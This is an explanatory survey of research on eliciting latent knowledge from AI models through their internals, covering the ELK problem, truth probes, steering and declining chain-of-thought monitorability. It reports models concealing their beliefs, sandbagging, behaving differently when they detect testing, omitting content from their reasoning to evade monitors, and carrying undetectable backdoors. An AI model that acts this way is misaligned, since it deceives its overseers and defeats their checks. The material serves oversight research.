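# Using access to model internals to elicit knowledge from AI systems

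## Hidden knowledge in AI models and the kinds of access to it

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI system to report information that it holds and can use, but that it leaves out of its answers or that the person asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They had in mind systems that come to know more than the people who train them. "Knowledge" has its everyday sense here. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and they treat a model's beliefs as its internal picture of what causes what.

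A model's knowledge is "latent" if it is hidden from the questioner, even if nobody has concealed it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that steers by camera and LiDAR (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of points) and streams both feeds to its operator. The operator receives the same points as the drone but cannot interpret them, while the drone may have good guesses about the size and distance of whatever is in front of it. In other cases, the machine receives information that the person does not.

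Researchers can try to elicit a model's hidden knowledge by asking it questions or by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They disagree about how much examining these numbers adds to asking questions alone.

### Layers, activations and access

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list and information from earlier tokens to compute a correction, which it adds to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and the list at a given layer for a given token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token, outputs one token and repeats the process. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in the list,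 so it computes more than a million residual stream numbers for each token it produces.

Much of what a model's activations encode never appears in its output. For example, a model may have inferred a user's gender or occupation from context but have no reason to mention it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) recovered traits of this kind from activations, which people cannot interpret as raw numbers.

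Who gets to see the numbers is partly a matter of permission. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted the access that outside auditors might have:

- Black-box access lets an auditor write inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- White-box access opens up everything: the activations, the weights (the fixed numbers that training leaves behind and that determine what each layer computes), the gradients (which show how a small change in any number would shift the output) and the ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further.

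Their scheme also has a "de facto" white-box level, at which an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This level matters because companies guard their weights closely. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had mostly been black-box.

White-box access allows quite different methods. The least intrusive is to read activations without changing the model. An investigator can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, or an activation verbalizer, a second language model that describes activations in words. A more intrusive method is to add to the residual stream at a middle layer, or erase part of it, and see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the model uses the information in its activations, which reading them alone cannot establish. Fine-tuning a model until it reveals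 what it knows is also a more intrusive method.

The remaining use is as a training signal, where the training score depends on what happens inside the model as well as on its answers. ARC favoured this use. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered awards of $5,000 to $50,000 for solutions, ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that one would probably have to "open up the black box". It also warned entrants to expect a model to get good at exactly what they train it for. This applies to scores computed from internals too, so a method of reading internals that works on a finished model may stop working once it is used in the training score.

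### Three reasons an answer can be missing

Sometimes a model's knowledge stays hidden because nobody asked about it. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the model's activations and found cases where it believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. If that is the only obstacle, asking the model is an easy and obvious solution, but someone has to think of the question. A verbalizer seems useful here because its user doesn't need a question in advance, whereas a probe looks for a property that someone has already chosen.

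Sometimes the model withholds the answer. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Jacob Steinhardt (2026) of the research lab Transluce lists questions that overseers would like to settle, including whether a model sandbags (deliberately does worse than it could) and whether it has an objective it would deny if asked. Direct questions fail here. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that asking a model what it thinks is risky when the model has trained on deceptive behaviour or picked it up by itself. But investigators have a big advantage, because a person would often recognise the hidden fact on seeing it. Researchers can deliberately train test models to hide something and score every method against the known secret. They can also fit a probe on answers they know to be honest or dishonest. Indirect questioning may work too.

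The Opus 4.6 finding doesn't clearly fit either of these two cases. When a transcript doesn't mention a test, a reader can't tell from it whether the subject never came up or the model was withholding it, and the two possibilities call for different remedies.

Sometimes a model's answers were shaped by people who could not check them. Training rewarded whatever the evaluators judged correct, including their mistakes, so the model can give wrong answers without hiding anything in the ordinary sense. EleutherAI describes a milder version from the earliest stage of training, in which a model that learns to continue human text also learns human falsehoods, because the most likely continuation is not always true. Rephrasing the question or pressing harder tends to bring back the same answer, since the same habit produces it each time. Probes are also affected because they are fitted to labelled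 examples, and the labels come from the people who could not check the answers. A method can therefore work well on models that keep secrets and fail here without any visible sign.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues invented a story to illustrate this last case. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond, with many sensors and mechanisms that no human knows how to operate well enough. So the owners train a model, the predictor, to predict what a camera will show next, given the start of its recording and a sequence of actions. A search procedure tries sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people, with the diamond still in place.

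Some sequences of actions stop the thief, but others let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same reassuring video, so a search that rewards reassuring videos does not favor the sequences that stop the thief. Yet the predictor also got the video right in the cases with tampering, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly have done so without in some sense "knowing" about the tampering. The video doesn't reveal the tampering, but anyone can understand the difference between a camera that shows what is in the room and one that doesn't.

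The owners try to extract that fact by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They train it on situations they understand completely, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. The reporter scores well when its answers match the owners' answers.

Two very different reporters get full marks in training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. An evaluation simulator reports what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. People judge the training cases correctly, so the two agree on them. If the owners mislabeled a few cases, the simulator scores higher, as Karnofsky (2022) notes in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. In a robbery disguised by a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports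 that it is safe.

The reporter in this story already has white-box access to the predictor's internals, but it may still turn out to be a simulator. Access provides the information needed for an honest answer, and something else has to determine which of the two reporters the training produces.

Training could favour the simulator because its job is easier than the direct translator's. ARC located the core difficulty in mapping an AI's model of the world on to a person's. In its worked cases, the AI and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are webs of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator has to search the predictor's net for whatever corresponds to the human idea "the diamond is in the room", and that net may be enormously larger than the person's and may divide up the world differently. The simulator carries over the observations and then runs the person's own,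 smaller net from there. ARC told entrants to its contest to assume that this gap in effort could be arbitrarily large, and that tampering might leave no later trace because the thief could have replaced the whole camera feed with a good simulation. These are worst-case assumptions, and ARC conceded that such situations may never come up in practice.

Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" in place of the 2021 term "human simulator", because the evaluator need not be human. They also give a version of the diamond story that is about code. An engineer labels snippets of code as correct or faulty, and a model trains on the labels, all of which are right. The model may have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say about it. Both fit the training data, but they give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer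 to find. Friedl and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that no training on feedback about behaviour alone can rule out the simulator with certainty.

### Honest and truthful answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it matches what the model itself takes to be most likely. In slightly simplified notation from Friedl and colleagues, y is an honest answer to a question about the variable Y when

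Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′,

where Pr_A is probability according to the agent's own model of the world and o is what it observes when it answers. Truthfulness requires only that Y really equals y.

Their running example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. If the wind gauge jams at zero on a windy day, a model that doesn't know about the jam answers "calm", which is false but honest. A model that does know might infer from the other readings that it is windy, but still answer "calm" because its graders rely on the same gauge. That answer is dishonest, but a transcript of the exchange alone would not show the difference.

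Honesty is a fairer demand than truthfulness, since a model can always give its best guess but cannot always be right. It is also harder to reward, because a grader who can see the weather can check an answer about it but cannot see the model's best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and informed agent is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers is a natural way to try to train honesty. This approach is harder to use when graders cannot tell whether an answer is true. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty also assumes that the model and the questioner divide the world into the same variables. If the model has no variables that correspond to a question, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

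### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Overseers have had an easy alternative to examining a model's internals, which is to read its chain of thought. Leading models write out this working text before the final answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. This is black-box evidence because the chain of thought is itself output, and it helps only to the extent that the model writes out its reasoning.

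In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards present-day safety work. He wrote that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of its thinking happens without being put into words. His example was Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. He added that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

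Lindsey's team builds the white-box tools that this argument calls for, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a similar concern from its own tests a day earlier. The concern in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how far one can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

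The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed them no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes at most for the models tested before it. Recent models also got better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. A model that solves problems without written working isn't necessarily hiding anything, but it leaves less evidence for a monitor who reads only its written reasoning.

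Researchers who share this worry disagree about the remedy. Some argue that behaviour alone can never guarantee honesty. Others think models represent truth in a general form that a probe can read, or hope that a second model can translate activations into words. Still others prefer to use structure specific to one domain, such as a model's internal record of the board in a game. Sceptics reply that good questioning is enough. The disputes are over whether internal access works better than questioning, whether the methods reveal the model's own beliefs, whether they remain reliable when nobody can check the answer, and whether using domain-specific structure works better than general methods.

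## Why behaviour alone cannot guarantee honest answers

Two models can give identical answers to every question anyone can check, even though only one is honest. This is the main argument for examining internals, and Friedl and colleagues formalised it as a theorem in June 2026. The theorem has a condition that matters a good deal in practice. Using a model's internals avoids that condition but does not by itself make the model honest.

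### From a diagram to a theorem

Friedl and colleagues draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables are facts about the world, some are decisions, and one is the score the model is trained to raise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that whoever makes the decision can see that variable. In their code-checking example, Y is whether a snippet of code is correct, D is the model's answer, and E is the evaluating engineer's verdict. The score U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

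A variable is observable for a decision-maker if an arrow runs directly from it to the decision, and latent otherwise. People can still make good guesses about latent variables. For example, Neptune was latent for astronomers until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, but they had already inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. When a flaw is too subtle for the engineer to see, the correctness of the code is latent for the engineer, and E is only a best guess. The score can depend only on what the developers observe, so in these cases it rewards agreement with the guess.

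The theorem is about very competent models. Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as something that takes a set of circumstances (say, student exercises, or code written to fool reviewers) and produces a policy, or rule for answering. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected score in all of those circumstances. This sets aside mistakes caused by a lack of skill, so the remaining question is what the agent is aiming at.

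Training may not determine which goal an AI system learns. The training circumstances are ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both. In that case, an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal gets full marks throughout training, so a procedure that could return any agent with full marks could return this one. The agent goes wrong only in new circumstances, where the best answers for the two goals differ. Friedl and colleagues prove this as a lemma, then apply it to the goals of giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer that the evaluator would give.

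### A thousand snippets of code

Friedl and colleagues give no figures for the code example, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 snippets for training and gets every one right. A direct translator and an evaluation simulator both match all 1,000 labels. The engineer then judges 200 harder snippets, getting 150 right and wrongly approving 50 that each have a subtle flaw the model has noticed. The translator is right about all 200, but the simulator makes the same 50 mistakes as the engineer.

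If the engineer marks the answers, though, the simulator gets 200 out of 200 and the translator gets 150. Adding the hard snippets to the training set with the engineer's labels would therefore make matters worse, because the simulator would then beat the translator by 50 points.

Theorem 5.1 is the general version of this. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training,

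argmax_y Pr(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | o),

where o is what the model observes. In words, the best guess about the verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. If this happens in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random slips do less harm, because a model that cannot predict them may still do best by giving its honest best guess.

Theorem 5.2 covers the original 1,000 snippets, where the engineer's record is perfect. Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know it could return any of them. Then it may return the simulator. The proof compares a score for giving the most likely answer with a score for agreeing with the evaluator. The same answers earn full marks on both during training,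 so the conclusion follows from the lemma.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 shows that training can produce the simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training may also strongly favour some solutions, since gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights, finds some more easily than others. If it favoured direct translators, feedback on checkable questions would be enough. Christiano and colleagues thought this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer questions.

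Friedl and colleagues prove that behaviour cannot guarantee honest answers when developers don't know which of several equally successful agents their training favours. The paper's abstract omits this condition of indifference and so overstates the result. Developers usually don't know which agent their training favours, but they could work it out from a good enough theory of what gradient descent favours, without examining the model's activations.

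Friedl and colleagues assume shared concepts and consider only questions about the value of a single variable. Both restrictions make the problem easier, so dropping them is unlikely to make a guarantee possible.

Testing a finished model has a similar limit. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a clue that they are being tested. A finite set of tests cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when the clue is present. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning on examples to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the signal was only implicit. The experiment doesn't show how often models learn to do this without being deliberately trained to.

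A training score that uses activations can distinguish two agents that give the same answers, so Theorem 5.2 no longer applies. But the score must also favour the honest agent, which requires finding an internal property that translators have and simulators lack.

### Trying to favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for such a property in 2021 through a game in which one player proposes a method for training the reporter and the other invents a situation where that method would fail. The situation can be unlikely, as long as it is coherent.

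Penalising complicated reporters was proposed as a way to favour the translator, but it selects the simulator when the predictor is large enough. The proposal relied on the simulator being more complicated, because it has to contain a full model of how the person reasons, whereas the translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But only the translator grows with the predictor, so it eventually becomes the more complicated of the two. For example, if the predictor represents the world as low-level physics, a translator asked how many people are in the room has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid objects, and finally to people.

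Penalising computation time could favour the translator, because the simulator must work through the person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, translating its conclusions could itself be slow, and the simulator is then faster unless the training questions demand very hard reasoning. Making the questions harder doesn't always help, since some tasks, such as reading an encrypted message, are too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty than about the complexity penalty, and left open whether a clever set of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

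Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor works things out. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief took the diamond, whereas the simulator has to wait for the predicted video, which comes last. Developers could therefore penalise reporters for reading late activations. This fails if a careful thief rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owners are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is not yet settled. The simulator can therefore answer sooner than an honest reporter.

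The translator also depends on the details of one particular predictor, while the simulator should work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is reading and giving nonsense answers for all but the intended one. The check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of a few physical laws might.

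The last proposal was to compare answers across many inputs. If a reporter gives different answers in two nearly identical situations, mentioning tampering only where a person could spot it, that is a sign that it is a simulator. Consistency checks make a bad reporter harder to produce, since its answers have to agree across a huge number of possible situations. Christiano and colleagues suspected that there would always be some way to appear consistent, and that finding it could take less computation than translating a sufficiently complicated predictor. They acknowledged that this argument was far from conclusive.

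ARC then held its contest, which drew 197 proposals, and awarded 32 prizes. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a prize meant that a proposal had survived the counterexamples on ARC's list at the time, and ARC went on to describe new ones. One prize-winning idea was to penalise answers that change abruptly when the predictor's activations barely change. For example, a thief might put a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the tenth attempt is too quick for the video to catch. The simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, while the translator's answers hardly change. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then reverse a fact while barely changing the activations, so the penalty would apply to the translator too.

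A penalty that fails in the worst case might still work well on real models, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. Still, the proposals fail in a similar way. In each case, the internal difference between translator and simulator depends on how the predictor organises its knowledge, and researchers cannot learn this from access alone.

Another group of contestants suggested looking for traces of the simulator's model of human reasoning. For instance, developers could test how easily they can convert a reporter into a program that predicts human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was a scrambled simulator. It would give the same answers as the original, but reusing its parts for anything else would be as hard as building a new model of human behaviour from scratch. Cryptographers have studied this kind of scrambling for decades, and some of their results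 apply to neural networks.

### Hiding from someone who reads every weight

A bank might pay an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans, and the company could secretly build in a backdoor. Using a secret key, the company could then slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether the bank could ever detect such a backdoor.

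The first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key produce codes that nobody else can forge. The backdoor is triggered only by inputs that carry a valid code. The bank could run the original program and the tampered one side by side for as long as was feasible without finding an input on which they differ. This is a far stronger limit on behavioural testing than the 1,000 snippets, but someone who reads the weights might still notice the mechanism that checks signatures.

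Their other construction withstands such a reader. It applies to networks whose first layer computes cosines of random combinations of the inputs. The company uses the agreed algorithm and data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers, which contain a pattern that is invisible without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can tell the tampered network from a clean one, even given all the weights and training data, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. An efficient procedure is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

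*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger networks. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient procedure can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. This hides the signature check from anyone who reads the weights. However, the method is far too slow to use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that even the honest networks in this construction must contain scrambled programs. An auditor who found a scrambled program in an ordinary model would already have good reason to worry.

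Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for many deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor is a secret list of numbers. Adding it to any input changes the input a great deal but barely changes the output, so the trainer can make the network treat two very different inputs as nearly the same. The statistical distance between tampered and honest networks is roughly √(m/n), so the guarantee against detection is strong only when the first layer compresses heavily. If it compresses a hundred numbers into one, the distance is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Any test of the weights, however long it ran, would then flag tampered networks at most about ten percentage points more often than honest ones.

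The honest networks in this construction also contain such secret lists, and the weights barely reveal whether the trainer knows one. A model that has noticed tampering and doesn't report it is quite different, because it contains a computation to find. Also, in all of these constructions, a dishonest trainer plants the backdoor on purpose, usually in a network designed to make this possible.

Nobody knows whether ordinary training could produce anything similar. The Alignment Project's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of research questions from a fund set up by AISI, includes whether a more general backdoor could work without the special cosine layer. It also covers steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. Cryptographically strong versions usually need much longer chains of computation than a language model performs internally, and it is unclear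 whether gradient descent would reward a model for learning them. A companion list, *Computational Complexity Theory*, raises the possibility that backdoors are easier to detect in models whose overall structure is a small circuit, since most encryption needs large circuits. For now, the cryptographic results are good evidence against a universal method for reading networks, but weak evidence that today's models hide things this well.

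### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most of these results depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a famous assumption of this kind. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains it with a puzzle about switches. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and the rule holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. The refuted assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was that the time needed to solve this puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. The time OpenAI's algorithm needs grows more slowly than exponentially.

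The refutation of ETH does not contradict the assumptions behind the backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that lattice problems have no polynomial-time solution. The new algorithm is faster than exponential, but its guaranteed running time is still longer than polynomial. One can rewrite a lattice problem as a puzzle about switches, but the puzzle is much larger than the original problem, so solving it modestly faster need not speed up the attack at all. Similar reasoning applies to Goldwasser and colleagues' other white-box construction, which relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Obfuscation is at somewhat more risk, because the leading constructions assume that certain problems resist even some attacks that are faster than exponential. The refutation doesn't contradict that assumption either.

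The algorithm makes no practical difference for now. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A better algorithm could lower that threshold.

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor is safer still because its undetectability does not depend on any hardness assumption. They need lattice problems to be hard only to show that outsiders cannot find and exploit the same weakness. But ETH stood for 27 years before it fell, which is a reason to be a little less confident in other hardness assumptions whose main support is that nobody has broken them.

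### What a reading has to assume

If a network can conceal its workings from every feasible inspection, then a method that reads internals can succeed only on networks that are more obliging than that. Anyone who uses such a method is relying on structural assumptions about how the model holds its knowledge. White-box access doesn't make these assumptions true, but it does allow researchers to test them on particular models. The most important are:

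- The model represents the answer somewhere. The SmartVault predictor could hardly do its job without tracking the tampering, but a model that gets by on a shortcut may never work out the fact that its questioner wants.
- The representation is simple enough to find, for example a single direction in the space of activations. A predictor that works in terms of atoms and fields might represent the diamond only through an enormously complicated function of its activations.
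- The model's own view is separate from its record of other people's opinions. In all 1,000 training snippets, "this code is correct" and "the engineer would pass this code" are either both true or both false. A probe trained on those snippets could pick up either one, and if the model doesn't keep them apart, there is nothing better for the probe to find.
- The representation takes the same form on new questions, including those that nobody can check. ARC described a predictor that keeps a running list of claims about the world, where the place of each fact depends on the order in which the predictor noticed things. A probe that looks in a fixed place would find the right fact in one case and an unrelated one in the next.
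- The information is active at the moment of reading. A backdoored network may compute nothing unusual until the trigger arrives, and a model may know a fact perfectly well without bringing it to mind while it works on something else. In both cases the weights contain something that the activations do not show, and an investigator has to find an input that brings it out.

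## Reading truth directly from activations with probes

A probe trained on statements that people can check could also detect which statements are true when people can't check them. This depends mainly on whether the model's representation of truth is simple and takes the same form on new questions. Some researchers think that language models do represent truth in one simple way, whatever the statements are about.

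Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that language models learn to keep track of truth because it helps them predict text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. They trained a tiny one-layer model on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts in a few steps, but took longer to learn to separate true statements from false ones with a straight boundary. Experiments on pretrained language models were consistent with this explanation, though truth directions in large models could also have other causes.

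### Fitting a probe by hand

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. In symbols,

p(x) = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a probability. To fit the probe, researchers run a language model on statements labelled true or false, record an activation for each (usually at the last token), and look for weights that separate the two groups. The standard method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

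The difference-of-means method is simpler. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

w = μ_true − μ_false.

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers first used this direction to change what models say, and later to classify statements.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Two true statements have activations (3, 1) and (1, −1), and two false ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the difference between them, w, is (4, 0). The four statements score 12, 4, −4 and −12, so a cut-off at zero sorts them correctly. A new statement at (2, 1) scores 4 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 8, so the probe classifies it as true.

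These activations also depend on style: a formal sentence adds (1, 1) and a casual one subtracts it. Suppose style had three times as much effect. The true statements would be at (5, 3) and (−1, −3), and the false ones at (1, 3) and (−5, −3). The averages are the same as before, so w is still (4, 0), but the true statements now score 20 and −4 and the false ones 4 and −20, so one of each is misclassified. Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1), which cancels out style and gives both true statements a score of 2 and both false ones −2.

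The difference of means still better describes how these activations differ between true and false statements. Adding (4, 0) to the formal falsehood at (1, 3) gives (5, 3), the exact position of the formal truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) recommended the method for this reason. The best boundary for sorting statements need not be perpendicular to the direction that represents truth. When the new statements resemble the training set, a correction for how the activations vary can tilt the boundary while keeping the original direction. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still uses both methods as standard baselines for a small neural network.

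A probe works only if truth corresponds to a direction in the activations and no other property in the training set correlates with the labels. Otherwise, it may learn the wrong property and still score well.

### Early results and the problem of "not"

One of the first truth probes for language models was a small nonlinear neural network. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained it in 2023 on activations recorded while two language models processed true and false statements about cities, animals, chemical elements and other topics. They always tested it on a topic left out of training. At the best layer of Llama 2-7b, a model from Meta, it was right 83% of the time on average. Prompting a model to judge the same statements gave about 56% accuracy at best.

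Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same figures. But Azaria and Mitchell had made their false statements by swapping in random words, so many were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". With falsehoods that the model found plausible, accuracy at the same layer was 74% to 77%, depending on the training set. Average accuracy fell below 60% when Servedio and colleagues trained and tested probes on the models' own answers to trivia questions. That test was severe because it used only questions that the model got right in about half of ten attempts, and on some of them the model may have had no settled view for a probe to find.

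Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a more basic failure in Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which did not work on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe might detect whether words are closely associated instead of whether a statement is true. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. Training on both kinds of statement should help, because statements with closely associated words are then false half the time.

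Marks and Tegmark tested probes on simple, uncontroversial statements, using Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. They also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. Among negated statements about translation, true statements are usually less likely text than false ones (the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89), and probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later rechecked the datasets and found that the wording of the statements predicts truth little better than chance on most of them.

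Whether probes fail on negated statements also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a separate probe at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring the false ones above the true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled both kinds. The model seems to represent truth and the presence of "not" together in early layers and separate them later.

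Poulis and colleagues also found that the direction changes with the prompt. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Anyone using a probe therefore has to apply it at the same layer, and with the same style of prompt, as in its training. The probes also did much worse on statements that take several steps to check, which a later section discusses. The study covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

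### Steering as a causal check

To check that a model uses what a probe finds, researchers can steer it by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream.

Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They then added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if that statement was false, or subtracted the direction if the statement was true. An effect of 0 means the labels did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

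In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. The logistic regression direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about as accurately. This is what we would expect from the two-number example. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression had a slightly larger effect on true statements.

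A direction can also pass this test without representing truth. The difference-of-means direction for likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, even though it was a poor truth probe. This may be because the test statements were about Spanish words, where true statements are nearly always the likelier text. Steering can show that a direction influences the answer, but identifying what the direction represents requires other evidence.

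A direction can also track truth well but fail to steer a model toward it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted one probe to many kinds of truth and lying together, and it classified all of them well. But when they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along a general direction of this kind, its preference for correct answers over wrong ones fell by 0.07 in log-probability. Most directions specific to one domain raised the preference, by 0.05 on average. These effects are small, but Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a combination of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model says. A general direction could therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if it can't be used to correct it.

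### Searching for truth without labels

All of these probes learn from labels provided by people. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without these labels, using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

CCS starts with a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". It writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−), and records the model's activation for each. One version is true and the other false, but they also differ in that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and does the same for "No". It then looks for a linear probe p that makes this quantity as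 small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

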